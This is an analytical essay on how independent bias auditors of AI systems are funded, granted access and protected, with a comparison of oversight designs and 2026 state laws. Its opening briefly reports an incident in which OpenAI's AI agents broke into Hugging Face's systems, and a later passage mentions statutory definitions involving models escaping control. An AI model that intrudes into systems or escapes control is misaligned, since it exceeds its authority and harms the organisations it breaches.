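A company that lets outside researchers in can still restrict what they investigate and publish. In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, three researchers from the non-profit evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. The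 incident did not involve bias, but a hiring company could impose the same conditions on a bias auditor. Security might justify the secure room and some of the deletions, but it is much harder to see how it would justify limiting the auditor to questions the company had approved.

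## Are universities, non-profits and public institutes independent?

A researcher who gets past a company's limits on access still needs a salary, data, computers and an employer who will let her continue the work. Most outside audits of bias come from universities, newsrooms, non-profit institutes and public bodies, all of which depend on others for money and data. Sometimes they depend on the company they are auditing.

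### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for money from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI since 2015, and 33 of these disclosed enough information to be classified. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. The count rises to 32 of 33 when past jobs, internships and company money for graduate study are included.

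These percentages leave out the 16 professors whose websites didn't show whether they had received such funding. The share who had ever had a company grant would fall from 58% to 39% if none of the 16 had one, and rise to 71% if all of them did. The share with any financial tie is at least 65%, so most of these professors had taken money from technology companies at some point.

The measure is broad. It treats a professor who spent one summer at Google as a student the same as one whose laboratory is funded by Google grants. Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses a Google internship, would count too. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers. Of the 83 professors who worked on AI and whose funding was known, 48 (also 58%) had direct grants.

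Abdalla and Abdalla accept the usual reply that funding doesn't prove findings are distorted. They don't claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, and they think most academics are honest and skilled. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), which measures the industry's presence in research on language technology, acknowledges that the extra money benefits the whole field. Gebru worked at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* criticised the company's software. Demonstrating distortion would require comparing the results of funded and unfunded studies of similar products, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* doesn't examine findings.

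But a funder can distort a field without changing any study's result. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the American tobacco industry's research council paid for much sound science, most of it unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Its lawyers rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. A technology company could likewise pay for many honest papers on mathematical definitions of fairness and none on whether its own products meet them. Google has treated funding as grounds for suspicion. When a campaign group criticised the company's links with academics, Google pointed out that its rival Oracle funded the group.

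Research on social media shows some evidence of this kind of selection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a tie was apparent from only 20% of the papers. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, as one would expect if companies preferred to support studies of their users' behaviour over studies of their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them. Many of the ties were only co-written papers, which need not involve money.

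The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a company tie. Journals draw their editors and reviewers from the same prominent people. Editors with a recent company tie handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, so peer review is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

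The evidence specific to fairness research is thinner. Google sponsored FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, in each of its first three years, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) collected members' views of the FAccT community, and one member wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". However, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 6% of academic papers on generative AI covered high-risk areas of use after release, slightly more than the 4% of corporate papers that did.

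Most AI papers do not acknowledge company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that about 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged funding from a company, while 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders. This is compatible with the 58% in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, because a professor who once had a Google grant may write many papers without one. The 10% is also a minimum, because papers do not always disclose company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published papers or the companies' lists of awards.

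### The companies' computers and data

A professor who refuses all company money may still need a company's resources. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power rather than scientific breakthroughs, and that the few companies that control these resources therefore have great influence over research. She compares their position to that of the US military during the Cold War, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. A researcher who will need the same access next year has a reason to avoid findings that would annoy the supplier, even if nobody censors her. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that academics can be formally free and still have a "material inability to investigate" important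 systems.

For bias audits, Whittaker's argument is stronger about data than about computing. *Gender Shades* needed only photographs and the access any customer could buy, but an audit of a screening tool may need applicants' records, which usually only the vendor or the employers have.

### Independence by permission

The best-documented attempt to do independent research with a company's data is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta worked with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, and let another academic, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not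 think others should copy it. The studies concerned politics rather than race or sex bias, but a bias researcher who wanted a platform's records might well get the same terms.

Wagner's account and the academics' own statement of terms, in NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, divide control as follows:

| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
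| Money | Took no payment from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Design | Proposed and chose the designs | Could refuse on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Raw data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Kept the data |
| Conclusions | Had the final say | Could not censor findings |
| Publicity | Used their own public relations team | Issued its own statement |

Two of the academics' safeguards conflicted. Researchers who study a platform's data often become temporary employees of the company, which lets them handle the raw records. These academics declined to do this so that nobody could say Meta employed them, and so they never had the records on their own computers.

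They therefore depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, because another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Academics with full control over what they publish can still miss a result because they don't know what data to request.

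Meta also influenced what the team could study and when the public learned the results. Some academics wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta allowed only changes such as a chronological feed. Its researchers recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent. Either way, the first four papers led to headlines that suited the company.

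Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used those papers to defend the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), he wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", and that the findings added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics had stopped Meta from publishing the statement before the papers came out, but had no power over its content.

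Meta also controlled the platform while the experiments ran. From about the start of November 2020, it made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to reduce the spread of untrustworthy election news. One experiment compared the normal feed with a chronological one during that period. Outside critics, whose work University College Dublin describes, pointed out the overlap, which means the "normal" feed was partly a temporary one. The changes were probably good for Facebook's users, but a hiring company could distort a bias audit in the same way, for instance by lowering its pass mark for a few months while researchers collected records.

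The academics came from a narrow pool. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, Stroud and Tucker joined on the recommendation of the founders of Social Science One and recruited fellow members. Social Science One arranges partnerships between companies and academics. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had already vetted them. But some were long-standing critics of the company. Wagner also noted that researchers in many other countries couldn't afford to do years of unpaid work, so a rule against taking money would keep them out.

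The pymetrics agreement was more generous, because the company handed over its records, but that was permission too.

### DAIR and its donors

Gebru founded DAIR with foundation money to escape this kind of dependence. *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it launched in 2021 with $3 million from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. Biometric Update, citing the Washington Post, reports $3.7 million and also lists the Rockefeller Foundation, whose contribution may account for the difference.

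DAIR's 2024 tax return, republished by the website Siviq, shows net assets of about $5.4 million. DAIR spent about $650,000 on salaries and benefits and about $1.05 million on "other expenses", so its assets would have covered those costs for roughly three years. This is a rough estimate, because the return is the only one Siviq lists for DAIR, which had previously operated as a project of another charity, and the figures may not reflect a full year's spending. Donors may also have reserved some of the money for particular projects.

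If researchers offend a donor, a reserve like that gives them time to find another, which is what Gebru said she would do. A large donor would not be easy to replace. In 2025 MacArthur gave DAIR $800,000 for 22 months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. That is about $436,000 a year, or roughly a quarter of the costs in the 2024 return.

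Having several donors helps only if they don't all leave for the same reason. Suppose an institute has four donors, each with a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000, but if they all follow the same change of fashion, it is 1 in 10. Some institutes that do critical research on AI share donors. Ford, one of DAIR's first donors, also approved a $1,015,000 grant for AI Now in November 2025 that ended the following August, according to the Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute Inc*. If Ford lost interest in the subject, two of the best-known outside institutes could lose money at the same time.

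Foundations have a great advantage over companies as funders of bias audits because an unwelcome result doesn't cost them sales. But company money can come through a charity. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, lists Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation among its backers.

### Governments

A public body has no customers to please and doesn't need donors, but politicians set its budget and appoint its leaders. In the United States, for example, President Trump issued an order on "woke AI" in July 2025, though it covered only what federal agencies buy and did not forbid anyone to study race or sex bias.

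The government's decisions in 2026 affected bias auditors more directly. In December, the EEOC reportedly voted 2–1 against the four-fifths rule and 2–1 against the yearly workforce figures, so one changed vote would have defeated either measure. University researchers can still publish what they like about hiring, but they have lost an official benchmark and a source of data without any company having to act.

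Elected governments are entitled to change policy, and a commission that nobody could overrule would have its own problems. But research is at risk when it relies on one government. New York City's audit law doesn't depend on the federal guidelines, and the comptroller who criticised its enforcement works for the state. Counting federal grants for work on race and sex bias before and after July 2025 would be a first step towards estimating how much bias research the federal changes have stopped.

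### Designing a test without being able to run it

Adan and colleagues studied how these dependencies combine in twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings. Most tested whether AI serves African users properly, and one measured cultural bias in medical chatbots, though few were bias audits in the narrow sense. The researchers searched for projects between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve. Three of them separately classified every project using public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

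Their framework, called PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. It splits power in two. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which a team can use these things and for how long, and adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it describes. The answers determine how far a team can choose its targets, publish, and keep going without anybody's approval. The projects fell into three patterns:

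| Pattern | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of the African team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outside Africa, or shared | Outside Africa | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African | Outside Africa, or none used | 5 | Partial in three; two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | African | African, wholly or partly | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

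A study of ultrasound scans is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the images, while researchers in Spain designed the model and did all the analysis. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and a say in the design. Computing power was not the obstacle, because the work ran on one ordinary graphics card.

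Uhura, a test of language models in six African languages, shows that an African team can be in charge of a test and still depend on a company whose models it is testing. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed Uhura and published the results. But the team used free credits from OpenAI to query the models, including OpenAI's own, and the company could have ended that access. Several co-authors also worked for OpenAI.

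Across the twelve projects, no team that controlled the design but not the infrastructure was rated more than partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The high ratings also depend on how leniently they treat grants. They rate Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, as highly independent although a grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for its computing. If they had treated that grant like company credits, only SAfriSenti would clearly have kept its high rating. In that project, South African universities used their own computers, paid for cloud services and relied on volunteers to label more than 115,000 tweets.

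To find out whether poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that assess AI models. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada is listed as running models in any of the tests, and Canada is a wealthy country, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The published reports don't record who chose the division of work, so both countries may have preferred other tasks.

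Kenya's role grew from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice when a scorer misread Kiswahili, but the published records don't show that they had the right to change the scoring or rerun the test.

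## Which institutional designs would protect independent audit?

Researchers who rely on a company's permission or a donor's support can lose either without having done anything wrong. Several proposals and a few laws would give some decisions about an audit to someone other than the company or donor. Five questions help compare them: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who grants access, who controls publication, and who can end the work.

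### Protection for staff inside the company

A company will always choose and pay its own staff, so reforms for in-house auditors have to work on the other three questions.

One reform would have the head of the audit team report to directors who don't run the business, and let only those directors dismiss her. American law similarly requires a committee of independent directors to appoint and oversee a listed company's financial auditor. A bias auditor with this protection could tell the board that a product "fails for Black women" before anyone softened the wording, and the executive whose launch she delayed could not dissolve her team. The protection is modest, because directors answer to shareholders, who also lose money when a product is late. But directors have no launch deadline of their own, and after a written warning they can't claim they didn't know about the problem.

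Reporting to the board doesn't inform the public, so a contract could let the auditor publish 60 days after she gives the company her draft and let the company remove only personal data and trade secrets. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) has a useful rule for such deletions, although it covers safety documents for the most powerful AI models, not bias audits. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. If a company followed this rule for bias reports and removed the results for Black women, readers would at least know that the results had been removed and what reason the company gave.

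A company that can't suppress findings may prefer not to look for them, especially if its lawyers think it is safer not to know how much its models discriminate. Guaranteed publication therefore works best alongside a duty to test. Regulators can also delay publication to encourage repairs. *Outsider Oversight* explains that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, keeps certain defects private if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. With a hiring tool, a similar delay would keep rejected applicants from learning for a year that the tool had treated them unfairly.

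An auditor whose managers ignore her can still go to a public authority, but the new American laws on powerful models do little to protect her if her subject is bias. The Illinois act forbids developers to stop or punish a "covered employee" who reports a danger to the state, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. Three definitions keep bias auditors out:

- The employer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A firm that sells a résumé screener built on someone else's model doesn't qualify.
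- The employee's job must involve the risk of "critical safety incidents", which are events such as deaths after a model escapes control.
- The report must concern a breach of the act itself or a danger from "catastrophic risk". This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control.

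California's law would not protect a fairness researcher who found that a model rejected qualified Black applicants twice as often as white ones. It covers neither the researcher's job nor this kind of finding, regardless of how many people the model rejected. Laws in other states don't provide the missing protection either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois protections go further than California's and that New York's law has none. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three laws focus on the most severe harms.

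Older laws may help. The Illinois act leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place, and Title VII forbids employers to retaliate against workers who oppose job discrimination. These laws are probably most useful to someone who can point to an illegal practice, and less useful to an auditor who finds that a chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish, which may be unfair without being illegal.

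The Illinois procedure would suit bias reports well. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, send those employees monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any director whom a report accuses. Legislators could extend the procedure to discrimination by widening the act's definitions. The act already requires "reasonable cause" for a report to the state, and a similar test here could address employers' possible objection that staff would report every disagreement over a fairness metric.

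### An oversight board for auditors

*Outsider Oversight*, by Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, draws its proposals from audits in finance, medicine, food safety and other fields. The three main ones are a national system for reporting incidents, a board to supervise auditors, and access to companies' systems, arranged by a public body.

The reporting system would let the public file complaints about algorithms, and regulators would direct auditors to products that attract repeated complaints. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors drugs and medical devices this way. Complaints can be a good guide to problems. In one study of American nursing homes, they predicted how the homes performed at later inspections.

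But some people are less likely to complain than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets to city hotlines. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, of whom 4% complain, and another wrongly rejects 3,000 people, of whom 1% complain. The regulator receives 40 complaints about the first tool and 30 about the second, so it audits the tool that harmed fewer people. Raji and her co-authors want the system to adjust for differences in reporting and to seek out reports from minorities. A regulator could also choose some products to audit at random, which would help when applicants don't know that an employer used software.

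The oversight board would decide who may act as an auditor, set standards for their work and discipline those who break them. It could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. Evidence from other fields mostly supports such a ban. Vehicle-testing stations with more to sell their customers were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits, and financial auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services later. One study of expert reports on company takeovers, however, found no loss of quality.

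The evidence on requiring auditors to rotate between clients is more mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays longer learns how the client's records work, which could take months on a platform that delivers millions of housing advertisements. A board could require a new lead auditor every few years and let the analysts stay.

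*Outsider Oversight* prefers accreditation by a professional body to government licences. Licensing tends to reduce the number of providers, and several studies found that changing the licence requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality. The paper would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics. Training would matter more than accreditation itself. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Bias auditors also have to choose the groups and the metric, so they have at least as much room to disagree.

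The paper's example of arranged access is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition. Companies run their models through a special interface, which protects the models while letting NIST measure their errors. But for years NIST didn't compare those errors across demographic groups. When it did in 2019, after *Gender Shades*, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST had excellent access but missed the problem because it hadn't looked for it. Arranged access therefore works best when the board also lets outsiders propose their own questions.

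The board would also keep a register of audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants, so that a company couldn't use a non-disclosure agreement to suppress an audit. Together, these changes would affect the answers to all five questions, especially if a regulator chose the auditor or a central fund paid her, as the paper recommends. The paper leaves open whether the changes should come from legislation or from the industry itself. It also warns that they may depend on one another, since access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

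### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has conflict-of-interest rules for auditors of very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires these companies to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the act at least once a year. An audit organisation may not:

- have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, or sell it any in the 12 months after;
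- audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years;
- accept a fee that depends on the result.

The auditors must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. The platform has to give them access to its data and premises, answer their questions and refrain from influencing them. The auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and explain anything they were unable to examine. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

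Article 37 therefore resolves the problem of access and most of the problem of publication, and it makes the audit mandatory. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* criticised the European Commission's original proposal for calling such auditors independent, and the final act kept the arrangement. The ten-year limit is also much longer than the three years Gujarat allowed its pollution auditors. An auditor that annoys its client in the first year could lose nine more years of fees.

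The best argument for Article 37 is that others can check the auditors' work. The Commission can investigate and fine the platform directly, and vetted researchers can seek its data under Article 40. An auditor who passed a platform later found to have broken the law would face questions about the audit.

These audits cover bias only indirectly. Auditors check whether the platform has assessed the systemic risks listed in the act, which include discrimination, but Article 37 doesn't require them to compare error rates or selection rates between groups.

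### The pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues would take both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the company. Their subject is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. Applied to a program that screens job applicants, their scheme would work like this:

1. Legislators decide which uses of AI need an independent evaluation. A company might use one model both to screen applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening might need an IVO.
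2. A fund administrator collects fees in advance from the companies covered. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the budget, and independent accountants check the fund every year.
3. A designation body, which does no evaluations itself, decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what work. Approval to evaluate classroom tutors doesn't cover hiring tools.
4. Qualified IVOs bid for the job by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the program, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed. An independent committee compares prices only among plans that are good enough. The company may object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a different one.
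5. The IVO asks the company for data. If the company objects, it has to propose an alternative, and if the two can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
7. The company can correct faults, which the IVO then retests, or dispute the findings. A panel of IVOs that took no part in the evaluation reviews technical disputes, and a reserve in the fund pays for it. Disputes that remain unresolved stay on the record.
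8. The company and the designation body receive the full report, as does a regulator or court if it needs to act, and the public receives a statement of its scope, overall result and limits.

The fourth step is the most useful for bias audits. The plan would name the groups and the metric before the IVO started testing, so neither the company nor the IVO could choose them afterwards to improve the result. Kalkar and colleagues also want reports to separate planned tests from later exploration. Two IVOs might still propose different, equally defensible plans, but a committee without a stake in the product would choose between them.

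The eighth step is the weakest for job applicants, because an "overall result" could be a sentence declaring that the tool met the standard. New York City's Local Law 144 has many faults, but it requires employers to publish impact ratios. A law that created a fund could require the same.

Charging companies in proportion to their revenue is fairer than charging them equally, but it can make a fund dependent on one company. Suppose a fund needs $1 million from three companies with yearly revenues of $900 million, $90 million and $10 million. An equal split would cost each about $333,000, or 3.3% of the smallest company's revenue. If each paid 0.1% of revenue instead, they would pay $900,000, $90,000 and $10,000. The largest company would then supply nine-tenths of the money, and in a voluntary scheme it could close the fund by leaving. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want legislation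 to compel payment.

Instead of pleasing the companies, IVOs would need to please the committee that assigns their work. If the committee wanted to look tough, IVOs might learn to write harsh reports, much as raters in the credit-rating experiment favoured the investor who paid. Rotation, published rules and the review panel would reduce this risk without removing it. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a well-funded market for evaluators. The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence that a scheme of this kind can make auditors more truthful, although the money came from researchers rather than the factories.

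### Which existing bodies resemble the fund?

Kalkar and colleagues take parts of their design from institutions in other fields. None of those institutions both requires industry to pay and has the auditor chosen independently.

| Model | Who pays | What the money buys | Limit as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Listed companies and broker-dealers, by law | Inspection of financial auditors | Companies still hire those auditors themselves |
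| Britain's "skilled person" reviews | The financial firm under review | An independent review that the regulator orders | Covers only firms the regulator singles out |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts | Meta decides whether to add more money |
| International Accord | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Safety programmes for garment workers | Brands can decline to join |
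| Health Effects Institute | Vehicle makers and the US government | Research on air pollution | Needs some public money |

The PCAOB shows that a law can make companies pay for oversight they don't control. Companies that don't pay its fee face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees the board. But the fee doesn't pay for the audits themselves, so the PCAOB's record is evidence for inspecting auditors, not for changing who pays them. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, and another in which inspections led weaker auditors to leave the market. A government that finds a pooled fund too ambitious could start with inspections and let companies keep hiring their own auditors.

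Skilled-person reviews are even simpler to set up. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review when it has concerns about a firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. A regulator of hiring software could use a similar power after a cluster of complaints, provided it appointed the reviewer itself. The drawback is that most products would never get a review, including those whose victims don't know whom to blame.

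Meta set up the trust for its Oversight Board with $130 million for the first six years and can't take the money back. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. This protects the members well, and in-house auditors have nothing comparable, but the board will run out of money unless Meta keeps contributing. Meta announced more funding in May 2026. A company could fund a university's bias research through a similar trust and so give up the power to punish researchers for a particular finding, though it could still let the programme's funding run out.

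### What the state laws of 2026 require

In 2026, American states passed four laws that deal directly with AI auditors or IVOs, but only one requires any company to undergo an audit.

| Law | Must a company have an audit? | Who selects or pays the auditor? | Is bias included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The company may pay the IVO | Not named, but not excluded |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client may pay reasonable compensation | If state law requires the controls under audit |
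| Connecticut's pilot | No | The state approves up to five IVOs | Only if the state's risk standards include it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for the largest developers | The developer selects and pays | No |

California's SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The company being assessed may pay an IVO "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result, and the IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each IVO must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment's findings. Designation could help buyers find competent auditors, but it leaves other decisions about the audit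 to the company.

The legislature also weakened the legal reward for passing. Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. This was probably an improvement, because a legal shield would have made a lenient certificate more valuable to companies that choose their own certifier. Connecticut's pilot lets companies use verification as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so companies there may also be tempted to seek lenient verifiers. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut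 Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting a "covered" audit, which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and an individual can't audit a company where she had a material role in the same subject during the previous 12 months. She also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on taking a job there for a year afterwards, so an auditor can still try to please a company during the audit and apply for a job there once it ends.

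AB 1405 also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but only those who work for the auditor and report their firm to the state for breaking the law's rules. It does not protect employees of the audited company who report a biased product. The auditor must state in the audit report what she was unable to assess, but AB 1405 does not require the company that receives the report to publish it.

Illinois has a stricter law, under which the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, but it may require her to work on its premises and may restrict her notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as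 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The developer still hires the auditor and makes the redactions, and no rule limits how many years the two can work together. The audit checks compliance with duties that concern catastrophic risk, so it would not cover even a severe racial bias. Law firms describe Illinois as the only state with such a requirement, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply.

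Two federal proposals, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, would have federally licensed IVOs assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The discussion draft would also override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection could reassure a small non-profit that fears being sued by a rich company, but it would also leave people without a remedy against a careless evaluator. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a scheme that is voluntary for everyone. It would suit bias auditors better because a licensed IVO could choose which risks to assess.

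None of these laws or bills requires a bias audit by someone the company neither chooses nor pays. Kalkar and colleagues list no such law in their survey of American legislation up to October 2026, but the survey covers only IVOs and related schemes. New York City requires bias audits but lets the employer choose the auditor. The closest American example may be Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, in which the Justice Department helped choose the reviewer, but the settlement applied only to Meta.

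More rules may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and called California's laws a signal of what is to come.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, who would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to public and political pressure. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

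Unlike an outsider, an embedded bias auditor could test a model before anyone used it to rank applicants, ask engineers why they chose the training data, and compare her results with the company's own. But she would have the weakest guarantees of any auditor not on the company's payroll, because the company decides whom to invite and on what terms, and a voluntary promise gives her no enforceable right to stay.

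A dispute over publication began almost at once, and Kalkar and colleagues report that such tensions already threaten the evaluators' independence. They also criticise Anthropic's commitment to provide "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague. Some secrecy is reasonable when an evaluator can read unreleased code, but a confidentiality clause covering everything she sees can also cover her conclusions. OpenAI, for example, could remove non-public information from the METR researchers' report. Kalkar and colleagues would allow confidentiality agreements but deny companies any discretion to suppress material findings, so someone other than the company would have to decide which findings are material.

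An embedded evaluator who works with the engineers every day may come to share their view of which faults matter. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Replacing evaluators regularly would help, but it would sacrifice the knowledge that made embedding them attractive.

Conflict-of-interest rules can address financial ties more easily than friendships. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule excluding anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does. They would also forbid independent verification organizations to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, which would be difficult for a consultancy such as Accenture, whose main business is advice. The standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues propose could also give every evaluator the same right to publish,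 so that a company would gain nothing by looking for an evaluator willing to give up that right.

### Cost, expertise and capture

All of these designs cost money, and the charges can fall on auditors who can't afford them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The enacted law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accountancy firm could afford but a university clinic probably couldn't. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000. Lower fees for non-profits would stop the register from reducing the variety of auditors.

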